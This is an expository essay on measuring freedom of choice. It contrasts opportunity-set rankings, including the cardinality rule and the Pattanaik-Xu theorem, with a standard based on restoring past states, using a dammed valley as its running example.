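# Measuring freedom of choice: opportunity sets compared with restoring past states

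## Two standards for keeping mistakes correctable

The measurement of freedom of choice is a small field on the border of economics and philosophy. Its central problem is to say when one set of options gives people more freedom than another. Economists developed the field mainly to judge welfare and development policy. The same problem arises for anyone who wants humanity's mistakes to stay correctable, because advice to avoid irreversible steps is little use without a test of what a step must preserve.

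Such advice is common in environmental law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992 and the United Nations climate convention, governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting on threats of "serious or irreversible damage". In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to set out the "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" that a proposed project would entail. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) compares these texts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* and finds the idea of irreversibility behind them poorly defined. The scientific literature is not much clearer. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 that used the concept substantively. Only about a quarter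 of those defined it.

LawAI, a research institute for the law of AI, takes a similar approach to the introduction of advanced AI. It recommends that democratic governments preserve their ability to make good decisions about transformative AI as circumstances change, a strategy it calls "radical optionality". Transformative AI here means AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the short term, the institute wants governments to avoid overregulation while they quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal powers they may need. The strategy is meant to preserve an ability to choose rather than a particular thing, such as the forest a conservationist wants to keep.

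There are two possible tests of whether a change is correctable. Under the restoration standard, it is correctable if someone or something can bring back an earlier state of the world, or a close enough copy. Under the option standard, it is correctable if the people it affects still have a rich enough set of options afterwards.

Writers often use both standards at once. In the abstract of *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein describes irreparable losses as ones where nothing can restore the previous state of affairs, then recommends paying a premium to keep flexibility for the future. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, provides a purer example of the restoration standard. Its *Annex VII Glossary* defines a disturbed state of a system as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery would take substantially longer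 than that time scale. The definition doesn't mention what people could do in the meantime.

### A dammed valley

Suppose a small town dams its river and floods the valley. Silt covers the fields, the orchards die, and the salmon that spawned upstream disappear. If the town drained the reservoir in fifty years, it would get a plain of mud instead of the old valley. By the restoration standard, the dam is a step nobody can correct, no matter how the townspeople live afterwards.

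By the option standard, the answer depends on how the townspeople live afterwards. In one version, the electricity goes by cable to a distant city. Farming and river fishing end, and a young person in the town can graze sheep on the hills or leave. In another version, the electricity and the stored water stay. Farms move to irrigated terraces, a cannery opens and then a technical school, and a young person who would once have had a choice of three livelihoods now has eight. The restoration standard rates both versions the same, because the lake and the drowned valley are the same in each. By the option standard, the first dam has taken away most of what the townspeople could do about their situation, while the second may have left them better able to change course than before.

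A change can also be correctable by the restoration standard but not by the option standard. Suppose a power company owns a low dam that has flooded a valley, and could restore the meadows within five years by opening the gates. The townspeople cannot make the company do this, and they have lost most of their livelihoods to the flooding. The change meets the restoration standard because the company can reverse it, but it probably fails the option standard because the townspeople have few options left and opening the gates is not one of them. If the town owned the gates, restoring the valley would be one of its options. The standards are therefore not wholly separate, and whether they agree depends largely on who has the power to restore the earlier state.

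Much also depends on what "close enough" and "sufficiently rich" mean. Eight livelihoods seem to offer more choice than three, but this is less clear if six of the eight are different shifts at the same cannery.

### States, options, grain and rankings

A *world state* is a full description of how things are at one moment. For the valley, it would include every tree and title deed, and what the inhabitants know and remember. The restoration standard compares the world state before the change with one that somebody could bring about later.

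An *opportunity set*, or *menu*, is a set of mutually exclusive options from which a chooser can pick exactly one. A combination of activities therefore counts as a single option, so "farm in summer and fish in winter" is one option and "farm all year" is another. The standard example in economics is the budget set, which contains every bundle of goods a consumer can afford at the going prices. The economists Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy also allow the options to be political candidates or lawful activities. They specify that the person has access to the menu now and will choose from it later, so anyone who assesses the menu does so before the choice.

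*Grain* is how finely one tells options or states apart before counting or comparing them. Farming a valley can count as one option, as three (barley, dairy, fruit), or as thirty, with no change in the valley. In *Sustainable Freedom of Choice*, the economist Hans-Peter Weikard (1996) asks whether alternatives can be assumed to be countable and, if so, what counts as one alternative. States have a grain too. At a coarse grain, "a farmed valley with a river in it" could come back. At the finest grain, no earlier state ever comes back, because time has passed, and critics have complained that this makes every loss irreversible.

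A *freedom ranking* orders menus by how much freedom of choice they offer. A menu is a non-empty subset of *X*, the finite set of all the options under comparison. For menus *A* and *B*, the economist James Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, writes *A R B* for "*A* offers at least as much freedom as *B*". If *A R B* holds and *B R A* does not, then *A* offers strictly more freedom, written *A P B*. If both hold, the two menus offer the same amount, written *A I B*.

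Theorists almost always require such a relation to be *reflexive*, so that *A R A* holds for every menu *A*, and *transitive*, so that if *A R B* and *B R C*, then *A R C*. Requiring it to be *complete*, so that at least one of *A R B* and *B R A* holds for any two menus, is more contentious. Foster does not assume completeness, and the most basic freedom ranking, inclusion, shows why one might hesitate to assume it. Under inclusion, *A R B* holds exactly when *A* contains everything in *B*.

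Before the dam, the town's menu is *A* = {farm, fish, graze}. If the dam leaves only {graze}, inclusion ranks *A* above the new menu, and few people would disagree. If the dam leaves {graze, cannery, teach}, neither menu contains the other, so inclusion does not rank them. With only five options in *X*, there are 31 menus and 465 pairs of different menus, and inclusion ranks only 180 of those pairs. Ranking more of them requires a further criterion for comparing menus when neither contains the other. Most of the theory consists of proposals for that criterion and objections to them.

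### Why an option nobody takes might matter

When a menu shrinks but still includes the chooser's favourite option, whether the chooser has lost anything depends on why choice is valuable. People can value choice *instrumentally*, for what it helps them get, or *intrinsically*, for its own sake. They can also value it in both ways.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen took up the distinction in a lecture to the European Economic Association in Copenhagen. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, describes standard consumer theory as entirely instrumental. A budget set is valued only by the one bundle that the consumer picks. If every affordable bundle except the favourite is removed, then under the theory the consumer is exactly as well off as before. Sen grants that this makes sense if choice has no value of its own. But he calls it a non sequitur to conclude, as economists often do without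 argument, that her freedom has not changed because she would have picked the same thing anyway. How much freedom a person has is a separate question from how much it contributes to her well-being, and from how much weight it has in judging what is good for society.

In Sen's best-known example, a man who can choose between *The Times*, some other newspapers and no newspaper at all reads *The Times*. The government then bans every paper except *The Times*. On the instrumental view he has lost nothing, because his favourite is still on sale. Yet he may now prefer to read one of the banned papers or, if he cannot get one, perhaps no paper at all.

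The reader's choices violate a basic axiom of rational choice, which economists call contraction consistency or Property α. Under this axiom, a person who picks *x* from a menu should pick *x* again from any smaller menu that still contains it. The reader picks *The Times* from {*The Times*, another paper, no paper} but "no paper" from {*The Times*, no paper}. Sen suggests that the problem is an incomplete description of the options rather than an irrational reader, and that picking *x* from a menu *S* (he writes *x/S*) is different from picking *x* from a smaller menu *T* (*x/T*). Ordinary language sometimes has separate words for the two, as when a person who goes without food is fasting if food is available and starving if there is none. When food runs out, even someone who had no intention of eating loses the option of fasting. The drawback of treating *x/S* and *x/T* as different options,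 which Sen states openly, is that Property α then rules out no pattern of choices, because the same option never appears on two menus.

The newspaper case proves less about intrinsic value than it first seems to, because the reader could have other reasons to stop reading the paper. He may distrust it because the government has made it the only legal one, in which case his loss is instrumental. Or he may resent the ban itself. Foster, following Sen's later work, separates the *process* aspect of freedom (who or what shaped the choice) from the *opportunity* aspect (what options were available), and a government ban involves both. If the rival papers had gone bankrupt instead, many readers would presumably have kept their subscriptions.

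Foster's own example avoids this complication, because nobody need have banned anything. Jill, a new graduate, most wants to be a civil engineer. In one setting that is the only occupation open to her, and in another she chooses it from many attractive occupations. She ends up in the same job either way, so anyone who thinks she has something more in the second setting is giving weight to options she does not take. Weikard says that whether people do this is an empirical matter. He can imagine a reader who cares only that the newspaper he reads is still available, but he thinks most people want to make their own decisions, including their own mistakes.

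Even people who do not value choice for its own sake have a reason to keep options they do not now want, because they may later learn that they made a mistake. Weikard points out that someone who puts off a decision and keeps the options open can choose later with better information, and that with perfect information this reason would vanish, since one could pick the best course at once. Sunstein gives the example of an investor who buys land with gold under it. Mining the gold costs too much today, but owning the land keeps open the option of mining if the cost falls. Similarly, a town that does not yet know whether its dam was a mistake has reason to keep alternatives available.

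The option standard can thus rest on either the instrumental or the intrinsic value of having options, and the choice affects what counts as a rich menu. An option has instrumental value only if someone might come to want it, but it may have intrinsic value even if nobody ever would.

### Where the formal study came from

The intrinsic view is the older one in economics, at least according to John Hicks, whom Sen quotes. Hicks wrote that Adam Smith and the classical economists saw the efficiency of free markets as only a secondary argument for economic freedom, and that economists largely forgot the main argument over the nineteenth century.

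Formal work on opportunity sets began much later. The earliest work that Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy list is Jones and Sugden's *Evaluating choice* (1982), published in a law and economics journal. Sen's papers of the 1980s followed, including his Copenhagen lecture, published in the *European Economic Review* as *Freedom of choice* (1988), from which later writers took the example of the newspaper reader. Only four of the 18 works on the list date from before 1990.

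In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu introduced a new method. They listed three properties that a freedom ranking might plausibly have and proved that only the ranking that counts the options has all three. Most later theorists have worked the same way, starting from the relation "offers at least as much freedom as" and asking what follows from each condition they impose on it. The method is attractive because it makes disagreements easy to locate. Anyone who dislikes the counting rule has to say which of the three properties to give up. Within a few years, theorists also applied the approach beyond a single chooser. Weikard's 1996 paper uses freedom rankings to work out what the living owe to people not yet born.

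## What it would mean to restore a past state

The restoration standard looks simpler than a freedom ranking because it compares only two world states, but it is difficult to say what counts as restoring the past one. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III turned the standard into a rule of conduct, which Buhr and colleagues quote. The rule is that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that means they cannot later, if they wish, "put it back as it was".

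### The triviality objection

Nothing satisfies those words if they are taken literally. Sunstein points out that time is linear, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the working hours are gone for good. Even where divorce is easy, two people who divorce will still have been married. Inaction is irreversible too. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, nobody will have the oil when they would otherwise have had it. Sunstein argues that irreversibility depends on how one describes an act, and that any act is irreversible by definition if the description is narrow enough. The literal test therefore cannot help anyone choose, because every act and every refusal to act fails it.

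A defender of restoration can partly answer this by saying that the standard applies to states, whereas the afternoon Jones lost is a stretch of history. If the court and Jones's desk are the same the next morning as they were before the match, perhaps the old state is back, whatever happened in between. But a world state is a full description that includes what people remember, and Jones remembers the match.

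The objection also has a basis in physics. The second law of thermodynamics holds, roughly, that the disorder of an isolated system does not decrease. Uffink reports in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law* that writers on the subject, particularly Max Planck, have often argued that this law expresses the irreversibility of all natural processes. Even the textbook "reversible process" is an idealisation. Norton (2016) argues in *The Impossible Process* that the standard descriptions of it are contradictory because they describe a system as resting in equilibrium while it changes.

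The restoration standard would also be empty if it made every change reversible. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, note that people could in principle undo the effects of any change with enough time, energy and resources. They want a definition under which some changes are irreversible and others are not. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, likewise holds that a sensible conception of irreversibility is not empty. The option standard may face a similar problem, because every act closes off some option. To avoid emptiness, the restoration standard has to require less than an exact return.

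### Thermodynamic, medical and economic senses

Part of the difficulty is that "irreversible" has several meanings. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense. For each, he identifies what the term applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative.

The thermodynamic sense of "irreversibility" applies to physical processes and systems, such as milk mixing into coffee. It is descriptive, and the fact that the milk will not separate out again makes nobody worse off. After discussing the matter with Manson, the legal scholar J.B. Ruhl complained that people were using the term as a buzzword for something bad. Ruhl (2007) writes in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance* that the term is normatively neutral in the theory of complex systems.

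In medicine, "irreversible" applies to the condition of a living body, such as blindness that no treatment will cure. Saying that the condition will last is descriptive, but doctors usually speak of irreversible *damage*, which presupposes a healthy state to which the patient would want to return, so this sense seems to be partly evaluative. A change can also last without being harmful. Sunstein mentions air pollution that causes lasting biological changes in people, and says that everything then depends on how much harm the changes do.

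In the economic sense, an investment is irreversible to the extent that its cost is sunk, meaning that the investor cannot get the money back. In Sunstein's examples, money spent on advertising is sunk, money put in a bank account can be recovered, and money spent on office computers is partly sunk because they resell for much less than they cost. This sense also seems descriptive, since a sunk cost may have been well worth paying.

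Environmental usage is closest to the medical sense. Buhr and colleagues call irreversibility, as environmental scientists use it, a "thick" concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. This makes a restoration test easy to misuse, because showing that a change is permanent may seem to show that it is bad. As Sunstein remarks, the loss of a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet people take no special precautions against it. Pols and Romijn count education among the irreversible changes that may well be improvements.

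### Asking for less than an exact return

The most obvious concession is *tolerance*, which means accepting a state close to the old one. Ruhl asks only whether a system can get back on "approximately the same trajectory". Someone must then say how close is close enough. Climate modellers have one principled answer, which is among the definitions that Buhr and colleagues collected. Schwinger and co-workers simulated what happens if people emit too much carbon dioxide and later remove it from the air. They call an aspect of the climate reversible if its average afterwards lies within the range over which it would have varied anyway. By the same rule, if the valley's salmon run used to vary between 800 and 1,200 fish a year, a restored run that averages 900 is close enough. The rule suits quantities that fluctuate and have long records, but it doesn't help with something like a drowned graveyard.

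Losses within a tolerance can also add up. Suppose the town builds and removes ten dams, one after another, and each removal brings back 95% of the salmon present just before that dam was built. Every step is within a tolerance of 5%, but after the tenth only about 60% of the original run is left. The town can prevent this only by comparing each result with the original state instead of the state just before the latest dam.

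People who want a valley restored want it back in certain respects, not down to the position of each leaf. Someone therefore has to list the features that count, and that list determines how detailed the comparison with the past is. The hard choice is whether to list functions or particular things. If the list contains only functions, another large herbivore could fill the gap that the Javan rhinoceros would leave in its ecosystem, and a rebuilt Eiffel Tower could do whatever the present one does. Pols and Romijn, who give these examples, object that people also value the rhinoceros and the tower for their own sake, in which case a replacement does not restore them. Compensation differs from substitution, since a loaf of bread may make up for the loss of a glass of water without being a substitute for it.

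Whether a change counts as irreversible can depend on the timescale, even when everyone agrees about the facts. Buhr and colleagues reprint two definitions from successive reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Under the older one, a disturbed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the disturbance took. The newer one compares recovery time with the time scale of interest instead. If a flood ruins a meadow in a week and the meadow takes forty years to recover by itself, the damage is irreversible by the older definition. By the newer one, it is irreversible for a farmer who looks ten years ahead but reversible for a planner who looks two centuries ahead.

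Whoever picks the timescale therefore decides whose time counts. Two influential studies of climate tipping points, cited by Buhr and colleagues, distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A longer horizon is not always more cautious, because ice sheets can grow back over geological time but species that die out in the meantime will not return.

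A further concession is to count a state as restorable only if the cost of restoring it is bearable. Sunstein suspects that reversibility is a continuum, so the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse an effect. People can restore even lost forests, if at great expense. Ruhl writes of "high-resistance irreversibility", where the effort of getting back on track may be beyond a society's social and economic capacity. This approach is realistic, and AI researchers similarly treat reachability as a matter of degree when they score how easily an agent could return to an earlier state. But someone has to decide how much cost is bearable, and that depends on politics as well as engineering. Buhr and colleagues observe that calling a change irreversible may amount to a decision that its effects are "too costly to reverse". Moreover, if reversibility is only a matter of cost, then irreversibility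 is, as Sunstein says, one aspect of how serious a harm is, and a special principle for irreversible harms adds little to the ordinary advice to take more care over bigger ones.

Finally, one has to say *who* must be able to do the restoring. Pols and Romijn build their whole definition around this. A change is irreversible for a party X if it meets three conditions:

- X can expect the effects to last for X's lifetime or longer.
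- X does not have, and cannot acquire, the capacities and resources to undo them.
- The effects include the loss of something that X has reason to consider non-substitutable, or the creation of something that X has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

X, the agent who would undo the change, can be anyone from a single person to the whole of humanity. If all of humanity together could not undo a change, Pols and Romijn call it universally irreversible. Their example is a language that dies with its last speaker. If only some group cannot undo it, the change is locally irreversible. For example, the government of Tanzania has granted foreign investors 99-year leases on land. This may not be irreversible for the country, but it is for the smallholders who farmed the land, because none of them will be alive when the leases end.

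The definition explains why the valley whose dam belongs to a power company is an awkward case. The flooding is reversible for the company but not for the town, and there is no further fact about whether the flooding is reversible "in itself". The lifetime condition is less convincing. A six-year closure of the river could be irreversible for a woman of 85 but not for her granddaughter, while hardly anything would be irreversible for a state, which has no natural lifespan. The definition also brings restoration close to measuring freedom by opportunity sets. Pols and Romijn say that the main ethical difference between irreversible and reversible harms is that irreversible harms permanently close off options for action.

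### What environmental scientists mean by the word

Few of the scientists who write about irreversible change say which of these choices they have made. Buhr and colleagues registered their review plan in advance, searched three databases twice in 2023, and found 14,705 records after removing duplicates. They used a machine-learning tool to sort the records and screened 4,905 by hand, stopping when they judged they had reached saturation. At the full-text stage, they counted a use of either concept as substantive if it played a key part in an article's argument, rationale or results.

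Most of the 91 articles that passed this test gave no definition, although more than half used one of the two concepts as a key criterion of analysis. They were clearer about timescale, with about 55% placing the changes on a scale of decades, centuries or millennia and 18.7% giving no clear scale. A missing definition may do little harm within a speciality where everyone understands the word the same way. The 319 articles that used the terms only in passing are perhaps more worrying. About 65% of them left the meaning unspecified, and 38% contained a warning. The review left out books and research on combined social and ecological systems, so it is weak evidence of how people write about lost livelihoods or institutions.

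Buhr and colleagues found that "irreversible" is used in two senses. In the *relative* sense, a change is irreversible in relation to human concerns, for instance within a human timescale, though it might be reversible over a longer one. In the *categorical* sense, the change can't be reversed at all. Their examples of this second sense are extinction, total collapse and heavy water pollution.

The categorical sense still involves some awkward choices. Whether polluted water can be cleaned depends on the technology and the budget. Even extinction is a less certain example than it was, since the developers of "de-extinction" technologies claim to be able to overcome it, as Buhr and colleagues mention. Whether an animal made in a laboratory would count as a return of the old species depends on which features one has listed.

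Researchers are still working on a better definition of irreversibility. Jodoin (2024) proposes one in *A Conceptualisation of Irreversibility for Sustainable Development*. Buhr and colleagues more modestly recommend that authors specify scales of time and space, and say whether they are using "irreversible" as a scientific concept or as a means of communication.

### The case for restoration

The restoration standard is still usable. The town could rule that a dam is acceptable only if the town itself could bring back nine-tenths of the salmon and all of the hay meadows within thirty years, for less than a year's tax revenue. People could argue about each figure, but once they agreed, they could use the figures to test a proposed dam.

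A test of whether a past state can be restored has a fixed reference point. The valley was once undammed, so we know that state is possible, and the dam's builders cannot redefine the target afterwards to suit what they have built. This advantage is smaller where the world would have changed anyway. Schwinger and co-workers compare their climate with a simulated climate rather than a past one. The simulated climate has the same total emissions but never overshoots, and it never existed. A town whose salmon were already in decline would have to choose as its reference point either the run in the last year before the dam or an estimate of the run it would have had without the dam.

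People can also check a restoration against records. Surveyors can compare the fields with old maps, and biologists can count fish. A richer set of options is harder to check, because most options are things that nobody has done. How much people can check depends on the kind of loss. In a passage on tipping points in the Earth system, Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023) contrasts observable losses, such as a species, a glacier or a river, with creeping ones, such as the disappearance of industries that can no longer sustain themselves. Sunstein's later work on irreparable harm adds that outsiders may never know whether someone has done enough to repair a loss.

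For long-term decisions, the most important advantage of restoration is that it seems to need no forecast of what people will want. If the town can bring the old valley back, its grandchildren can decide whether they want it, and nobody today has to guess their choice. This is strictly true only if everything comes back. Once the town has to list the features that count, it must again guess what people will want. In *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann (2019) asks why people worry much more about losing the Great Barrier Reef than about a local pond being filled in, when the loss of the pond might be just as irreversible. Spiekermann concludes that an account of which losses matter needs a substantial theory of what will be valuable to future generations.

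The remaining advantage of restoration is that it protects unique things. Sunstein's analysis is the most useful on this point. He thinks people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have one of two conceptions of irreversibility in mind. The first comes from economics and concerns flexibility. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which the authorities must decide whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. If they cannot yet assess the costs and benefits, and expect to learn more, it is worth paying something to wait. Waiting is valuable because it keeps a choice open, so this conception really supports the option standard. It also does not always favour conservation, because money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered either.

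Sunstein's second conception comes from environmental ethics. When people call the loss of a species irreversible, they mean that something qualitatively distinctive has gone, that it has no real substitute, and that they never valued it on the same scale as money. A wild river may owe its value to its origins and history, and an artificial watercourse along the same route would not adequately replace it. Maron, Ward and colleagues apply a similar idea to conservation policy in *Ecological Irreplaceability in the Era of Nature Positive*, arguing that a net gain of nature depends on respecting the irreplaceability of some ecological assets. In the town that gained a cannery and a technical school from its dam, eight livelihoods instead of three may well be a richer menu, but the salmon are gone, and under the restoration standard no number of new livelihoods makes up for them.

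Sunstein does not treat unique things as infinitely valuable. People give up only a limited amount to protect them, and unique goods may be at stake on both sides of a decision. Valuing uniqueness is also in tension with tolerance. The more weight one gives to uniqueness, the less willing one should be to accept a close copy, but a standard that accepts no copies is open to the triviality objection again, because a destroyed rock or refrigerator, as Sunstein notes, is also gone forever. The town therefore has to decide which of its unique things are worth keeping if it wants to protect the salmon without protecting every refrigerator.

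## Counting the options

The simplest way to tell whether one menu is richer than another, as the option standard requires, is to count the options. Under the *cardinality rule*, *A R B* holds exactly when |*A*| ≥ |*B*|, where |*A*| is the number of options in *A*. Unlike inclusion, this rule can compare any two menus. With five options there are 465 pairs of menus, of which the rule ranks 355 strictly and treats 110 as ties. If the old valley offered three livelihoods and the town with the cannery offers eight, then by this rule the dam has increased freedom of choice.

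Few people would accept the rule without an argument. It matters in the literature because Pattanaik and Xu derived it from three conditions that look much harder to reject than the rule.

### Three conditions and a proof

Weikard restates the conditions in symbols. In the notation used here they are:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: {*x*} *I* {*y*} for all options *x* and *y*. A person with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is, so all one-option menus offer the same freedom, namely none.
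- *Strict monotonicity*: {*x*, *y*} *P* {*y*} for any two different options. A second option gives some choice to a person who had none.
- *Independence*: for all menus *A* and *B*, and any option *z* that is in neither, *A R B* holds if and only if *A* ∪ {*z*} *R* *B* ∪ {*z*}. Here *A* ∪ {*z*} is the menu *A* with *z* added. Adding the same new option to two menus, or taking away one that they share, leaves their ranking as it was.

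The theorem is that the cardinality rule is the only reflexive and transitive relation that meets all three conditions. The theorem does not need the assumption that the ranking is complete, because completeness follows from the conditions. Checking that counting satisfies the conditions is easy, but showing that no other ranking does takes three steps.

*Step 1: menus with one option tie.* This is simply indifference between no-choice situations.

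*Step 2: menus of equal size tie.* Suppose all menus with *n* options tie, and let *A* and *B* be different menus with *n* + 1 options each. If they share an option, removing it from both leaves two menus with *n* options, which tie, so by independence *A* and *B* tie too. If they share nothing, replacing one option in *A* with one from *B* gives a menu *C* that shares an option with each. *C* therefore ties with both, and by transitivity *A* ties with *B*. For example, {farm, fish} and {cannery, teach} have nothing in common, but {farm, cannery} overlaps with each. Since one-option menus tie, so do two-option menus, then three-option menus, and so on.

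*Step 3: larger menus rank higher.* Adding a new option to any menu makes it strictly better. If *d* is an option already on the menu and *e* is the new one, then {*d*, *e*} *P* {*d*} by strict monotonicity. By independence, adding the menu's other options to both sides, one at a time, preserves this strict ranking, so the whole menu with *e* ranks strictly above the whole menu without it. If *A* has more options than *B*, some part of *A* is the same size as *B* and therefore ties with it. Adding the rest of *A* to that part, one option at a time, improves it at every step, so *A* offers strictly more freedom than *B*.

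### A warning about the conditions

Pattanaik and Xu did not mean this as a recommendation. In their summary of the paper, they call the result "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options". The philosopher Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, says that they thought the conclusion absurd and later rejected some of the conditions because of it. Since the conclusion follows logically from the conditions, anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one of them.

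Foster weakened the conditions one at a time to find which was responsible for the result. If we replace strict monotonicity with the weaker requirement that a second option never reduces freedom, only one more ranking becomes possible. That is the trivial ranking in which all menus offer the same freedom, so strictness contributes very little to the result.

Foster then splits independence into a part about adding options and a part about removing them, and objects only to the part about removing. Two menus may tie because they share one outstanding option, and once that option is removed, one menu may be much better than the other. If we keep only the part about adding, along with the milder monotonicity, the possible rankings are what Foster calls *censored* counts. Under a censored count, extra options increase freedom up to some number *k* and make no difference after that. If *k* is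 four, eight livelihoods offer as much freedom as four, and both offer more than three. This suits the option standard fairly well, since the standard requires only a *sufficiently* rich menu, but the theorem gives no way to choose *k*.

Foster attributes the result to the condition of indifference between no-choice situations. If single options are all interchangeable, menus can be compared only by size. On this reading, the theorem describes what happens when people try to measure freedom with almost no information about the options.

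Theorists still count options, however. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) adapts the count into an index of a person's freedom of choice under a mechanism, a set of rules that turns several people's choices into one outcome. It also repeats Pattanaik and Xu's own criticism that the count rises even when a new option has no relevant difference from the old ones.

### The red car, the blue car and the train

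To illustrate that criticism, suppose one commuter can get to work only in a red car, and another only by train. Neither has any choice, so {red car} *I* {train}. If both also get the use of a blue car, independence requires that the menus still tie, so {red car, blue car} *I* {train, blue car}. Yet the second commuter can now choose between driving and taking the train, while the first can choose only the colour of the car.

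The problem is the independence axiom. The blue car is nearly the same as the red car and quite unlike the train, so it adds much more to a menu with only the train than to one with only the red car. Independence rules out this difference, because it requires that what an option adds not depend on the options already there. The derivation also uses indifference between no-choice situations, but that seems harmless here, since each commuter did start without a choice. It doesn't use strict monotonicity.

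A fourth option, a blue train, shows that independence causes the problem even without the assumption that single options tie. If {blue car} offers at least as much freedom as {blue train}, then adding a red car to both implies that two cars offer at least as much freedom as a car and a train. If {blue train} offers at least as much as {blue car}, then adding a red train to both implies that two trains offer at least as much as a train and a car. Either way, two vehicles of the same kind offer at least as much freedom as a mixed pair. Giving each option a fixed weight and adding up the weights does not avoid this result, because sums of weights also satisfy independence. Under independence, the only way to avoid it is to refuse to compare a car with a train.

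This argument uses only the part of independence about adding options, which Foster regards as beyond dispute, so Foster's censored counts fail the test too. One repair is to count groups of similar options instead of single ones, which requires a measure of similarity. A defender of counting might reply that two cars differing only in colour should have been listed as one option. That may be right, but then most of the work of measuring freedom is deciding which options to list as separate.

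### Options that nobody wants

Weikard reports Sen's suggestion that gaining the option of being beheaded at dawn may not add to your freedom. This is an objection to strict monotonicity, and a measure of similarity would not answer it, since being beheaded is very unlike most people's other options. By the cardinality rule, a town that lost farming and fishing but gained three kinds of work in a lethal mine would be freer than before. Sen also objected to indifference between no-choice situations. Suppose you may go home only by hopping on one leg, or only by walking normally. You have no choice in either case, but Sen thinks it absurd to say that you have exactly as much effective freedom when you must hop.

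Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, describe each option by how well a person would do in several respects, such as nourishment and mobility. An option is *dominated* if another on the menu is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. They hold that dominated options add nothing to freedom, and they point out that every option on a long and varied menu may be dominated by one on a shorter menu. Other theorists count only *essential* options, whose removal would make the menu strictly worse. Every option is essential under the cardinality rule.

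The usual reply is to distinguish how much freedom a person has from how much that freedom is worth. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, lists this among the distinctions to settle before ranking menus. On this view, the option of being beheaded gives you slightly more freedom, but the addition is worthless. Cote agrees that the quality of options affects the value of freedom and not its extent, and says that anyone who denies that two people without any choice are equally unfree has "blown a hole in their theory of freedom". This seems a good answer to the case of hopping home, because the person who must walk is better off but has no more choice. It is less useful to the town, because people who want mistakes to stay correctable want options that somebody could use, and they could score well on a measure of extent alone while keeping nothing of value.

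Unwanted options can matter because people turn them down. Cote cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who argues that a way of life may be important to us partly because we chose it over others. Someone who stays in the valley after turning down a job in the city has chosen the valley over the city, which a person with nowhere else to go cannot do. This gives us a reason to count many options that people reject, though it hardly applies to an option like being executed.

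Counting also assumes that people never take a bad option by accident. Foster credits the economist Walter Bossert with pointing this out. If a person has even a small chance of ending up with an option unintentionally, adding a disastrous one can leave them worse off. This assumption is a particular problem for the option standard, which is of interest only because people make mistakes.

### Freedom's non-specific value

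The best reason for ignoring preferences altogether comes from the political philosopher Ian Carter, who distinguishes two ways freedom can be valuable. As the philosopher Michael Garnett explains the distinction, liberty has *specific* value as liberty to do some particular thing, such as practising a religion or crossing the street, and *non-specific* value simply as liberty.

Cote compares freedom with money. People can sensibly want more money before they have any idea what they will spend it on, even though money is valuable only for what it buys. A thing can therefore have non-specific value, which does not depend on any particular use, without having intrinsic value.

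Cote sets out Carter's four arguments that freedom has this kind of value. One is that we can explain a suddenly freed prisoner's joy without supposing that there is any particular thing the prisoner now wants to do. Another is that our ends change and we are often unsure what they will be, so it helps to have plenty of freedom when the time comes. Carter also appeals to the liberal principle that the state should be neutral between ideas of the good life, which seems to prevent it from ruling on which freedoms are worth having. The remaining argument is that part of being autonomous is being able to take risks, hold to a principle or admit a mistake, and people can do these things in the course of almost any action.

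In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter (2021) explains why this calls for a measure that ignores how good the options are. If more valuable options made people freer, the measure would track values other than freedom, and talk of "more freedom" would add nothing. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka had concluded that we can do without the idea of overall freedom, but Carter thinks this was only because they considered no measures except value-based ones. Matthew Kramer proposes a compromise that multiplies the physical extent of the actions open to a person by factors reflecting the value of those actions. Carter objects that the multipliers still depend on the value of being free to do specific things.

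The argument from changing ends is the most relevant to keeping mistakes correctable. But like any instrumental reason for keeping options, it covers only those that somebody might come to want, so it does not support the option of being beheaded. It suggests that we should consider possible future preferences rather than ignore preferences entirely. The argument from neutrality does support ignoring them, at least for a government that has to measure its citizens' freedom. But even if freedom has non-specific value, that does not make counting the right way to measure it. The case of the two cars is just as troubling, because it involves no preference between driving and taking the train.

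### What counts as one option

Counting options requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. The philosopher Hillel Steiner, whose work Carter builds on, measures a person's freedom as *F* / (*F* + *U*), where *F* is the number of actions that nobody prevents the person from performing and *U* is the number that somebody does prevent. Someone with 30 open actions and 10 blocked ones scores 0.75. Describing the actions differently can change this score even when the person's situation stays the same. If we redescribe one open action as ten different actions, the score rises to 39/49, or about 0.80. If we instead split one blocked action into ten, it falls to 30/49, or about 0.61.

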